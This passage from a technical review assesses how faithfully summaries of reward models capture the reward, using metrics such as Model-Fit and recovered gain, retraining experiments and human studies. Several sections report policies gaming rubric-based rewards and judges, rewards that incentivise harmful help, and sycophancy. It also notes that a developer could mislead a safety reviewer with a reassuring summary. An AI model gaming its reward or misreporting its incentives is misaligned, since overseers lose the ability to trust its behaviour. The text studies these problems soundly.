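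The advertised "> 90% of reward behavior" comes from this result and is one mean reward divided by another. In a summary for general readers, Chen and colleagues describe it as over 90% of what the scoring system was incentivising. Readers could easily misread this as meaning that the list contains 90% of the incentives, or that it explains 90% of the variance in reward.

Explained variance and Model-Fit can rank two summaries in opposite orders. In the earlier example with an easy and a hard prompt, summary W had an R² of only 0.10 but reproduced every difference between answers to the same prompt. GRPO uses only those differences, so a policy trained on W should do as well as one trained on the target. Summary P had an R² of 0.90 but gave every answer to a prompt the same score, so a policy trained on it would learn nothing.

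### Recovered gain

Reward scores have no natural zero, so dividing one mean reward by another doesn't give a meaningful ratio. Suppose the mean target reward is 8 for the untrained model, 9 for the summary-trained policy and 10 for the target-trained policy. Model-Fit is 9/10, or 0.90, but the untrained model already gets 0.80. Training on the summary achieved only half the improvement that training on the target did. The table shows what happens to these figures if we add the same number to every score, which doesn't change the policies.

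| Added to every score | Untrained | Summary-trained | Target-trained | Ratio for the untrained model | Model-Fit | Recovered gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 50% |
| +90 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 50% |
| −8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| −20 | −12 | −11 | −10 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 50% |

Model-Fit can take almost any value, and when the rewards are negative, the worse policy has the higher ratio. The last column stays the same because it uses only differences:

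recovered gain = (summary-trained − untrained) / (target-trained − untrained),

where each term is a mean target reward. Multiplying all the scores by a positive number doesn't change it either.

Anyone who knows the untrained model's ratio, F₀, can convert a Model-Fit of F into recovered gain:

recovered gain = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀).

A Model-Fit of 0.90 after training corresponds to a recovered gain of 80% if the untrained model had 0.50, and 0% if it had 0.90. If the untrained model had 0.95, the recovered gain is −100%, because training on the summary made the policy worse.

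Chen and colleagues saved a checkpoint at step 0, before any training, and they plot Model-Fit against checkpoints, so the left end of each curve should give F₀. This is the first value to look for in the plots, but they don't quote it when they discuss the results. They also don't explain how they scaled the open reward models' raw scores before dividing. The planted rewards are easier to interpret because the judge's lowest mark fixes the bottom of the scale, although a model that writes clear and harmless answers before training would start well above it.

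The starting ratio can be high with real reward models. In the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues described earlier, the starting policy would have scored 16.37 / 16.94 ≈ 0.97 relative to the best trained policy.

Recovered gain is less precise than the Model-Fit ratio, which may be one reason to prefer the ratio. Suppose single responses in the example have a standard deviation of 2 and the researchers test each policy on a separate set of 100 prompts. The 95% confidence interval is then about 0.85 to 0.95 for Model-Fit and about 26% to 74% for recovered gain. The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, because 100 prompts are too few to determine how much of a two-point improvement the summary reproduced. Using the same prompts for all three models would help, as would more training runs.

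### Why equal rewards don't mean equal behaviour

Two policies can earn the same reward in different ways. Suppose a reward model values detail and friendliness equally, and training a policy on it adds one point of reward from each. Training on a summary that lists only detail might instead produce a policy that gains two points from detail and none from friendliness. Model-Fit would be 1 and recovered gain 100%, even though users would notice that the two policies behave differently.

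A rare behaviour has little effect on either figure. In the earlier example, a behaviour adds 3 points to the reward and rises from 1% of responses to 7% under selection. If a summary omitted it and the new policy never learned it, the mean reward would fall by about 0.06 × 3 = 0.18 points. Model-Fit would be 0.98 if the target-trained mean were 10, and recovered gain would be 91% if the whole improvement were two points. Both figures would be just as high if the missing behaviour were giving advice on crimes.

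Zero-Shot's results suggest that this happens in practice. Its Model-Fit sometimes approached Obj-Disco's, but it found no harmful objective in any of its 34 runs in the separate safety study. The two experiments used different reward models, so their results are only loosely comparable.

Another weakness of the planted rewards is that language model judges supply both the target reward and the summary's scores. An answer that a judge wrongly rates as clear or thorough can raise both, and Model-Fit would count that as a success. The open reward models provide a stricter test because their scores don't come from a judge.

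Two policies can earn the same target reward through different behaviour. To check whether the summary-trained policy has done so, researchers can compare its response length, refusals and judge's score on each objective with those of the original policy. Chen and colleagues also asked people which policy's responses most resembled the original's.

### Scores above 1

The summary-trained policy sometimes earns more target reward than the policy trained on the target. Chen and colleagues attribute this to random variation or to the size of the summary's scores. They regard it as a sign that the summary is a strong proxy for the reward, so they don't penalise it.

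Larger scores can produce this result even if the summary is no better. A summary that predicts exactly twice each reward has the same effect on training as halving the KL penalty, so the policy moves further from the starting model. If rewards are normally distributed and training finds the best policy in each case, the gain in reward doubles. In the example above, the summary-trained policy would reach 12, for a Model-Fit of 1.2 and a recovered gain of 200%.

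If the target-trained policy is the best possible one for its reward and penalty, any policy with a higher mean target reward must have a larger KL divergence from the starting model. Otherwise, that policy would have done better on the original training objective. Developers chose the penalty to prevent this extra divergence, so they may not want it.

Scale is a more likely explanation for the PPO runs than for the GRPO runs, since GRPO usually divides score differences by their spread within the group, which cancels the scale. Another possibility is that the target-trained policy had not finished learning. The GRPO runs lasted only 300 or 500 steps, and Razin and colleagues found that a less accurate reward can raise the true reward faster early in training.

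A Model-Fit of 1.2 therefore indicates as large a departure from the original policy as one of 0.8. Their average is 1.0, which would look like a perfect fit, and this is a reason to report runs separately. Comparing the two policies at the same KL divergence would remove most of the effect of scale.

### Replacing an objective

Retraining can also test whether changing a summary changes the resulting policy as intended. Chen and colleagues ran such a test in the follow-up to the safety study, where they replaced a harmful objective with a safety one. The original list contained the harmful objective (weight 0.52), relevance and factual information (0.24), and directness (0.06).

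The list published for the retrained policy consists of factual correctness and avoidance of private information (0.39), less offensive or harmful language (0.31), and detail (0.18). Together with the ten clean runs, this suggests the edit changed what the policy learned.

But Obj-Disco was the only check, and Chen and colleagues don't report how often either policy helped with illegal requests. Counting harmful answers to the same prompts before and after the edit would be much stronger evidence. They also don't report whether the new policy remained as helpful.

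The edit removed a harmful incentive and added a safety incentive. The safety incentive would probably make a policy safer even if the original list had been wrong about the harmful one, so the result is weak evidence that the list was right. Training another policy with only the harmful incentive removed would separate the two effects.

The new policy also learned from the edited list alone, so it missed whatever else the reward model had captured. A developer could keep the rest by leaving the reward model in place and subtracting the unwanted objective's weighted score from its output. This would also test the summary more directly, because the subtraction should work only if the objective and its weight describe something the reward model rewards.

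### Changing the weights of a constitution

Gaebler and colleagues tested edits on a larger scale with three language models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B), repeating the following procedure for each.

1. The model scored candidate responses on the 89 criteria drawn from Anthropic's constitution. It also ranked the responses by how well they followed the constitution as a whole.
2. A regression found the weights that best reproduced these rankings.
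3. The researchers changed a few weights and used the new weighted sum to select the best response to each prompt from a fixed pool.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the selected responses and tested it on new prompts, including kinds of prompt that they had left out of training.

For sycophancy, the edited reward was

r′ = r − β × σ × (score for sycophancy + score for performative independence),

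where σ is the standard deviation of the original reward and β ranges from 0 to 2. An additional setting puts these two scores ahead of everything else. "Performative independence" means moving away from the user's opinion for show. Without that term, a model could avoid the penalty by contradicting everyone.

For both scores, a judge removes the user's opinion from the prompt, gets a new answer from the model, and checks how much the original answer differs from it. Praise for a good poem therefore doesn't count as sycophancy if the model would have praised the poem anyway.

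| What the edit rewards or penalises | Prompts for fine-tuning | Prompts left out of training | Effect on the three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards conservative arguments and penalises liberal ones, or the reverse | 1,000 questions on 18 political topics | 7 other political topics | Answers moved towards the favoured side, including on the new topics |
| Rewards helpfulness | 1,000 harmful requests | Other kinds of harm, such as psychological harm | Answers became more helpful and more harmful |
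| Penalises sycophancy | Feedback on 1,000 poems and maths solutions | Feedback on arguments | Ratings of the same text depended much less on whether the user liked it |

The political edits moved the models over a political range about as wide as the one among existing chatbots, but had little effect on harmfulness. Rewarding helpfulness made some models more liberal, mainly the versions of Gemma that the researchers had pushed hardest toward conservatism. Knowledge scores changed little. On a test of instruction following, Gemma generally did better than before fine-tuning, and the other two models did worse.

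The original weight on sycophancy was positive only for Gemma. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS, yet the penalty reduced sycophancy in all three. An edit can therefore work even when the summary showed no fault, as may have happened with Obj-Disco's replacement objective.

The design also made success fairly likely. In the sycophancy experiment, the pool contained five responses to each text, which the model had written to justify ratings from 1 to 5. Responses were selected from this pool using the edited reward, so the model only had to imitate the selected behaviour. Each setting had one training run, so the published confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between runs.

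Lower fidelity can be an advantage. In a further experiment, the weighted sum reproduced biased labels less faithfully than neural reward models did and led to a fairer policy. Gaebler and colleagues took preferences between two job recommendations and changed some of them to match gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary neural reward models learned the bias and carried it over to film recommendations. Policies trained with the weighted sum changed little, because its criteria can show that a model treats men and women differently but not which group gets which job. Part of this difference may come from the training data, since the researchers also fitted the weighted sum to unaltered rankings from the other experiments, while they trained the neural models only on the altered job preferences.

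None of this tests a summary of a separate reward model. For GPT-OSS on harmful requests, the weighted sum's rankings correlated at only 0.35 to 0.45 with those of five open reward models. Gaebler and colleagues also leave open what would happen if the policy wrote its own responses during training and could search for ones that fool the judge.

Other experiments suggest this danger is real. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the policy's score on a fixed rubric kept improving, while its score from a more expensive, independent judge rose and then fell. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained policy beat its starting model on the rubric but lost to it when strong judges compared their answers without a rubric. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a strong model write answers designed to exploit rubrics from eleven generators. The model succeeded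 on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, although these rates depend heavily on which model checks the answers.

A policy that ends up worse than its starting model has a negative score under the recovered-gain formula, though its Model-Fit may still be fairly good. A short training run may end before the policy starts to get worse, so a good result after 500 steps doesn't show that a summary is safe to optimise for longer.

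### The missing test for ARGO

Sodhi and colleagues say that ARGO's rubrics still need an end-to-end test of this kind. Researchers would edit a learned rubric, train a policy with a judge that follows it, and measure the targeted behaviour and any new faults.

One example in the ARGO paper would suit a test of whether editing the rubric changes what a policy learns. The paper applies ARGO to a reward model that scores the appearance of web pages, and the resulting rubric ranks content, layout and typography above usability. In the comparison shown in the paper, the reward model preferred a page with broken buttons. Researchers could give usability more weight in the rubric, train a policy on it, and count how many of the new pages work. They would also need to train a policy on the unedited rubric, because replacing the reward model with a judge that applies the rubric could change the pages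 even without an edit.

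## Human evaluation of objectives and their descriptions

Researchers write summaries of reward models for people to read, but most of the tests so far do not involve human readers. R² and Model-Fit depend on a judge's scores, and the judge may understand an objective such as "gives concrete steps" differently from a developer. Studies with people test five separate things: whether people score responses on an objective as the judge does, whether they can recognise the objective from examples, whether it helps them predict the reward, whether a policy trained on the summary seems to them to behave like the original, and whether they find the descriptions useful.

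Chen and colleagues ran three human studies on Obj-Disco with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short tasks. Movva and colleagues checked whether their descriptions were useful by asking three machine learning researchers.

| Question | People | Judgments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people score responses as the judge does? | 15 | 400 | correlation of 0.497 |
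| Can they pick the right objective from four, given examples? | 20 | 400 | 39.9% correct, or 25.5% with random examples |
| Which policy's responses look most like the original's? | 16 | 480 | Obj-Disco's in 35.6% of cases |
| Are the descriptions helpful? | 3 | 141 | 41 of 47 rated helpful |

### Scoring responses from a description

In the first study, each participant read an objective, a marking guide and some example responses, then scored a new response. The participants' scores had a correlation of 0.497 with the model's, so the two sets share about 25% of their variance. Chen and colleagues conclude that their automatic check partly captures whether people can interpret an objective, and they see room for improvement.

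The published results don't include the average absolute difference between the two sets of scores, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether people's scores would pass that check, which allows a difference of 0.15. If both sets have the same average and standard deviation, and their differences are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.497 implies an average difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. People's scores would then pass if the standard deviation were 0.15, with an average difference of 0.12, but fail if it were 0.25, with an average difference of 0.20.

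A weak match between people's scores and the judge's also limits how well a reader can predict reward from a summary. Suppose a summary has one objective and the judge's scores on it explain 90% of the variance in reward. If people's scores are related to the reward only through what they share with the judge's, their correlation with the reward is 0.497 × √0.9 ≈ 0.47. Scores that someone assigned by hand from the description would then explain only about 22% of the variance.

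Some of the mismatch is probably noise in individual people's scores. If two participants' scores for the same response had a correlation of 0.5, even a perfect predictor of the average person's score couldn't correlate with one person's scores at more than √0.5 ≈ 0.71. Chen and colleagues don't report how well the participants agreed. Pooling scores for several objectives could instead raise the correlation. If most responses score high on detail and low on biased language, the participants' scores and the judge's will both show this pattern, even if they disagree about which responses are more detailed. Calculating the correlation separately for each objective would avoid this problem.

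The participants also had a marking guide and examples, which most readers would not have. Someone who saw only the phrase "increase response informativeness and detail" would probably match the judge less closely.

### Recognising an objective from examples

Obj-Disco illustrates each objective with a few trajectories of responses from successive checkpoints. It gives each trajectory a score of

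exp(−Σₜ (uₜ − f(t))²),

where uₜ is the judge's score for the response at checkpoint t and f(t) is the curve fitted to the policy's average scores. The program then adds trajectories one at a time, balancing this score against variety of subject.

In the second study, people saw sets of four trajectories and chose which of four objectives best described the trend in each set. This method selected half of the sets, and the other half were random. GPT-4o-mini wrote the three wrong options after reading the same trajectories. People chose correctly 39.9% of the time with selected sets and 25.5% with random ones, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

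The selected examples clearly helped, but not much. If participants either recognised the objective or guessed among all four options, they recognised it about 20% of the time, or (0.399 − 0.25) / 0.75. Participants shown random examples did no better than chance, even though the correct objective was one of the options. This matters to anyone who hopes to discover a reward model's objectives by reading a few responses from training.

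The task may have been unnecessarily hard. A wrong option that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same trajectories could also be true of them, for example if the responses became both more detailed and better organised. The selection formula also favours typical trajectories over ones where the change is much easier to see. If the policy's average score rises from 0.5 to 0.6 between two checkpoints, a trajectory with exactly that rise gets the maximum selection score of 1, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.9 gets 0.84.

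### Comparing the behaviour of policies

The third study checks retraining. Participants read a prompt and a response from the policy trained on the target reward, and chose which of four other responses matched it best in style, tone and content. Three of the four came from policies trained on different summaries, and one came from the base model before alignment. All the experiments used open reward models and GRPO. The last column includes only judgments in which participants chose Obj-Disco or the alternative in that row.

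| Source of the response | Chosen as most similar | Obj-Disco's share against this alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Obj-Disco | 35.6% | |
| Zero-Shot | 27.1% | 57% |
| Base model | 20.6% | 63% |
| Iter-Filter | 16.7% | 68% |

People judged Obj-Disco's response closest to the original in 35.6% of cases, more often than any other option. This isn't necessarily a low score, because two responses from the same policy can differ a good deal, so even a perfect copy of the original policy would not win every time. Researchers could find the highest realistic score by including a second response from the original policy among the options. Without that comparison, 35.6% can't be converted into a measure of fidelity.

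Chen and colleagues write that Obj-Disco captures more than 90% of reward behaviour, "a finding further corroborated by human evaluation". The human evaluation supports only the weaker claim that Obj-Disco's policies resemble the originals more often than the alternatives do. Participants did not estimate what share of the reward a summary captured, and they might have made the same choices if Model-Fit had been 0.7. The scoring and recognition studies concern the objectives' wording and examples, so they provide no evidence about the 90% figure.

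### Many judgments from few people

The published margin of error for the 35.6% is 4.3 points, which is what the standard formula gives for 480 independent judgments. But 16 people made about 30 judgments each. One may have matched responses mainly by length and another by tone, so judgments from the same person are likely to resemble one another. A common correction is

effective number of judgments = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

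where N is the total, m is the number per person and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. The value of ρ is unknown here. If it were 0.05, the 480 judgments would be worth about 196 independent ones and the margin would be 6.7 points. If it were 0.1, they would be worth 123 and the margin would be 8.5 points.

This matters most for the comparison with Zero-Shot. By the reported percentages, people chose Obj-Disco 171 times and Zero-Shot 130 times. If the judgments were independent, a simple test on these 301 choices would give a p-value of about 0.02, or 0.06 after a correction for three comparisons. With ρ at 0.05, the uncorrected value rises to about 0.13. Chen and colleagues report a corrected value below 0.010 but don't describe the test. Obj-Disco's lead over Zero-Shot is plausible but not established. Its leads over the base model and Iter-Filter are large enough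 to remain significant after the correction, and so is the advantage of selected examples over guessing in the recognition study.

A better analysis would calculate each person's preference between two methods and then compare the 16 results. More participants with fewer judgments each would also help. In the scoring study, harsh and lenient markers may have lowered the correlation as well as making it less certain. Subtracting each person's average score would reduce this effect.

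### Names for learned features

Movva and colleagues start from numerical features and name them afterwards, so they measure description fidelity to check that each name fits its feature.

1. GPT-5 writes five candidate descriptions of a feature, using different examples for each.
2. A smaller model reads a description and 300 new pairs of responses in which the feature is active. It answers +1 if the description fits response A better, −1 if it fits B better, and 0 if it fits neither.
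3. The program calculates the correlation between these answers and the feature's values, and keeps the description with the highest correlation.
4. It discards the feature if the correlation isn't statistically significant after a correction for the number of features.

With 32 features and 300 pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass, so a description that passes may share only 3% of its variance with the feature. Passing shows that a description is related to its feature, but not that it describes the feature well. Even a perfect description wouldn't reach a correlation of 1, because there are only three possible answers and the feature's strength varies continuously. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that short descriptions are incomplete and advise users to look at examples with a range of feature values.

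Their second check compared features with raters' written reasons, as described earlier. The match rate was 60.4% for active features and 33.3% for random inactive ones. If we treat 33.3% as the rate of accidental matches, the active features account for about 41% of the reasons that would not match by accident. People wrote the reasons, but a language model did the matching. The researchers also note that people are often bad at describing their own reasoning, so a match shows agreement with raters' accounts of their choices, which may differ from the actual causes.

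Every feature matched at least 32 of the 5,000 reasons, but that minimum is weak evidence. Four random features together match a third of reasons, so one random feature probably matches about a tenth. A feature active in 320 pairs could therefore get 32 matches by chance.

In the last check, three outside researchers answered two yes-or-no questions about each of 47 descriptions, all of features with large and statistically significant effects on people's choices. At least two of the three called 41 of the features helpful for understanding what people prefer, and at least two called each of the 47 interpretable. Movva and colleagues fairly call this a basic "sniff test". The researchers said whether they could easily tell if a response showed the feature, but were not asked to do so, and a plausible but wrong description would probably have passed too. Including some descriptions of features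 from unrelated data would have shown how easily the raters say yes.

### An exact sum with uncertain labels

The names matter even when the arithmetic is perfect. SARM, a reward model that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, describe, calculates its score as a weighted sum of sparse features:

r(x, y) = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ(x, y),

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. To build it, the researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the activity halfway through a language model. They remove the layers above that point and connect the features directly to the reward. Training on preference data then sets the weights and adjusts the layers below, while the autoencoder's encoder stays fixed. With an 8-billion-parameter starting model, there are 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any response.

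This sum is the reward itself, so its R² and pairwise agreement are perfect by construction, whereas other methods approximate a reward after training. SARM is also a good reward model. Its largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a Skywork model with more parameters.

Readers rely on the feature labels to interpret the sum. GPT-4o writes each label after reading passages in which the feature is active. It labelled feature 60427 "ethical considerations" and found no clear deviations from that theme. Of the three printed passages, one is about not asking for sensitive information by email and another suggests discussing equality and respect. The third, "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask," has little to do with ethics. The feature might respond to polite endings or offers to change the subject, which are both common in chatbot refusals.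 A developer who trusted the label would think the model rewards ethical reasoning when it may partly reward a stock phrase.

Labels can also overlap. The same sentence about reusable, modular code appears among the examples for both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Movva and colleagues test whether their descriptions predict where a feature will be active in new text, but Zhang and colleagues don't report doing this for their labels. They do acknowledge that the features aren't guaranteed to correspond to concepts people want.

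They also changed a feature's weight to see whether the reward moved as intended. Scores for good answers to safety-related prompts rose, and the distribution of other scores hardly changed. But they had chosen the feature by comparing its activity in preferred and rejected answers to safety prompts. The result would have been the same whatever label the feature had, so the experiment supports the choice of feature but doesn't test the label.

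A sum is still easier to interpret than some alternatives. The reward model in *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates how strongly a response aligns with each of 256 directions taken from a sparse autoencoder, then passes these numbers through a small neural network. Even if every direction had a perfect name, a reader would have no fixed weight showing how much each one adds to the reward.

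### Label scores that depend on the procedure

Automatic scores for labels are themselves unreliable. In van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the researchers repeatedly scored labels for the same sparse features of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They changed one part of the procedure at a time and used four kinds of score:

- simulation, where a model predicts from the label how active the feature will be at each token
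- detection, where it picks out the passages in which the feature is active
- fuzzing, where it decides whether highlighted tokens fit the label
- purity, which measures whether the feature's strongest activity occurs only with the labelled concept

The table gives the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that each feature gets the same score every time. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 when there is no consistency. The first number in each cell is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

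| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of example passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

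All the scores except fuzzing are fairly stable when only the wording changes. They are much less stable when the example passages change, even when the new passages come from the same collection. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. Differences between collections are easier to explain, since a feature may have a clear meaning in ordinary prose and none in computer code, but the scores also changed between two similar collections of general web text.

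Together, these choices accounted for more variance than the type of autoencoder did, for every kind of score and both models. Pythia's average detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text even though individual features moved up and down the ranking, so average scores hide the problem. Similar labels can also get different scores.

An intraclass correlation depends on how much the features differ, just as R² depends on the spread of the rewards. If all the labels were about equally good, small random changes would bring the correlation close to zero. The low values therefore show that a single run can't reliably identify the best-labelled features, but not that the labels are bad.

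van der Ben and colleagues studied features of ordinary language models, so the numbers may not carry over to reward models. Movva and colleagues' check may be steadier, since by their account it uses more than ten times as many examples per description as earlier work. Repeating it on several random draws would show whether the same descriptions pass each time. For a summary of a reward model, it would be sensible to do this at least for any objective that might lead a developer to change the training data.

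### Predicting a reward after an explanation

None of Obj-Disco's crowd studies asks people to use a summary to predict the reward. Researchers in robotics have proposed ways to test this. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, consider rewards that are weighted sums of features, the same form as most summaries of reward models. They suggest four measures of how well a person understands one:

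- The person describes in their own words what the robot cares about and how much.
- The person picks the relevant features from a list and assigns relative weights.
- The person chooses the best of several possible behaviours.
- The person demonstrates the behaviour they think would earn the highest reward.

To score the first two measures, they list the true features and every true statement that one feature has a larger weight than another. The score is the number of items in both this list and the person's, divided by the number in either. In the wine-stain example, the true list has six items: concrete steps, warnings and a friendly tone, plus the three comparisons of their weights. Someone who names steps and a friendly tone, and says that steps count for more, scores 3/6. If they also say that length matters, but less than steps, they add two wrong items and score 3/8.

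The score for a demonstration is

1 − (R\* − R_H) / R\*,

where R\* is the highest possible reward and R_H is the reward of the person's demonstration. This simplifies to R_H / R\*, so it has the same problem as Model-Fit when the reward has no natural zero. Choosing the best behaviour avoids this and is easy to adapt. People would read a summary, see two responses to a prompt, and say which one the reward model scores higher.

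Such a test needs a control group that sees no summary, because people may predict many of the model's choices from their own taste, like the judge without principles in the tests of Inverse Constitutional AI. *Simulatability* is the usual name for how accurately people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) replaces the people with language models. One model learns to predict another model's outputs with explanations, a second predictor learns without them, and the difference in accuracy measures how much the explanations help. This is cheaper than recruiting people, and the paper cites evidence that people tend to rate higher-scoring explanations as more useful. But the predicting model has the same architecture as the model it predicts, so it may benefit from explanations that a person would find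 unhelpful.

Sanneman and Shah point out that people can understand every feature and weight in a reward function and still be unable to work out which behaviour is best. They expect lists of features to work better for simple rewards and examples of behaviour for complex ones. They also expect people to understand less when they are doing another task at the same time. Their paper proposes an experiment on these questions, with settings that range from a simple grid to a simulated moon landing.

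More recent robotics studies test ways to help people correct a reward. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people compare pairs of robot movements, with or without an explanation of what the robot needs to learn. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) compares three ways for a robot arm to request a demonstration: with no guidance, after showing what it would currently do, or after naming the feature it is unsure about. Both studies mainly measure the quality of the reward that the robot learns from people's answers. In the first, people also rate how easy and understandable the questions are, so the results can distinguish an explanation that helps from one that people merely like. In a similar test for reward models, developers would read a summary and write new training pairs to correct a fault, and researchers would then check whether the retrained model still has it.

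### Trusting a misleading explanation

People may also trust an explanation they should not. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested this with law students and a bail model that predicts whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime. They first asked 47 students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. The students most often ruled out race and gender, and most often wanted the model to use previous time in jail and missed court dates.

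The researchers then built a model that instead used race and gender but neither of the facts about the defendant's record. They wrote three explanations of it, each a set of rules that reproduced almost all of its decisions. Each of 41 students saw either the model's real rules or one of these explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Decisions reproduced | Would trust the model |
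|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the defendant's record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with the defendant's record only | 98.2% | 88% |

Trust depended on which facts appeared in the explanation, even though all three explanations fitted almost equally well. Each group had only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the effect is large enough to be convincing. If 9.1% was one student in 11 and 70% was seven in ten, chance alone would produce a gap that large in less than 1% of such experiments. The instructions had warned all the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

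Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that an explanation can mislead even if it fits the model perfectly. In their proof, a forbidden fact and an acceptable one always have the same value. The model uses the forbidden fact and the explanation uses the acceptable one, so they agree on every case. This is the same problem as with length and detail, except that here a reader may approve a model they would otherwise have rejected.

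The researchers designed these explanations to mislead, by leaving out the forbidden facts and favouring those that students wanted. A summary of a reward model can have the same effect without anyone intending it. Obj-Disco's lists vary from run to run, and a developer who published the most reassuring one could report a good fit and still mislead a safety reviewer.

Lengthening an explanation isn't a simple remedy, because people have more trouble predicting a model's outputs from longer explanations, according to Lakkaraju and Bastani's description of Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018). Letting people ask questions may work better. When six other students could explore different explanations of the bail model, for example by asking how it treats defendants of different races, only one trusted it. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but this approach suits reward models well.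 A reviewer could ask for a separate summary of how the model scores answers to harmful requests, where a general objective such as detail would be less likely to obscure permissiveness.

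## How much has to be captured

A developer with all these measurements still has to decide whether a summary is good enough. Some researchers think no summary of a black box is good enough, and others think it depends on the purpose. Many papers simply compare their result with a round number such as 90%.

### Can a summary ever be good enough?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model on every input would make the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user who can't tell which 10% is wrong can't trust the rest either.

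Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin points out that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. The race term in the linear model may therefore have been making up for curves the model couldn't fit. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

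Rudin proposes building a model that people can read from the start. A three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Gaebler and colleagues follow this approach when they train directly on their weighted sum.

The best reply to Rudin is that a readable formula may have unreadable inputs. Much of Rudin's evidence comes from data with meaningful columns, such as age. A chatbot's response has no such columns, so a language model judge has to supply the scores, and the judge is itself a black box. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that "inherent interpretability" is a claim to test like any other. Researchers once treated attention, the weight a network gives to each word, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. An auditor examining someone else's reward model also can't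 use Rudin's remedy.

Jacovi and Goldberg agree that every explanation loses information, so anyone who looks for a counterexample will find one. They conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness, for particular tasks or kinds of input, and ask whether an explanation is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful. Under one of the strict tests they describe, a method fails if it gives different explanations for models that behave identically. Obj-Disco would fail this test, since four runs on one reward model gave four different lists. But detail ranked first in all four lists, which is enough for someone who only wants to know the main incentive.

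"Sufficient" fidelity means nothing until someone names a purpose and a pass mark, and researchers can choose both after seeing their results. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the exact criteria to future work. Developers can avoid this problem by writing down the purpose, the measure and the pass mark before they run the test.

A fixed figure has the same advantage, because nobody can move it afterwards. But it only works if everyone calculates the same statistic on similar data. Suppose that, for responses to the same prompt, the rewards and predictions are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then

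pairwise agreement = 1 − arccos(ρ) / π.

An R² of 0.9 corresponds to 90% agreement, but an R² of 0.5 corresponds to 75%. ARGO's 76% agreement would be an R² of about 0.53, so a pass mark of 0.75 would accept the rubric if its developers reported agreement and reject it if they reported R². The 90% that Chen and colleagues report is a ratio of mean rewards, not an R² or an agreement rate.

Fixed cut-offs for judges have a similar problem. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) adopts the psychometric convention that a reliability above 0.7 is acceptable, and treats low values as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu objects that reliability also depends on how much the responses differ in quality. In the simulation described earlier, a related statistic, KR-20, averaged at most 0.68, so a 0.7 cut-off would usually have rejected a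 good judge.

### The limit set by noisy judges

A figure is more informative when compared with the highest and lowest values it could reasonably have. Noise in the judge's scores sets an upper limit. Suppose a summary has one objective. Let T be the average score the judge would give a response over many attempts, and let S = T + e be its score on a single attempt, where the error e is unrelated to T and the reward r. The reliability of the scores is var(T) / var(S), say 0.8.

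Since e is unrelated to the reward, cov(r, S) = cov(r, T). The R² from a regression on S is therefore

cov(r, S)² / (var(r) × var(S)) = [cov(r, T)² / (var(r) × var(T))] × [var(T) / var(S)].

The first bracket is the R² that noise-free scores would reach, and the second is the reliability. Even if the reward were an exact multiple of T, R² could not exceed 0.8. If R² were 0.72, noise-free scores would explain 0.72 / 0.8 = 90% of the variance. The noise also shrinks the fitted weight to 0.8 of its true value, so a weight of 0.4 would appear as 0.32.

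Averaging several attempts raises the limit. With four attempts per response, the reliability becomes 4 × 0.8 / (1 + 3 × 0.8) ≈ 0.94. Objectives that rise and fall together also raise it a little, because their errors partly cancel.

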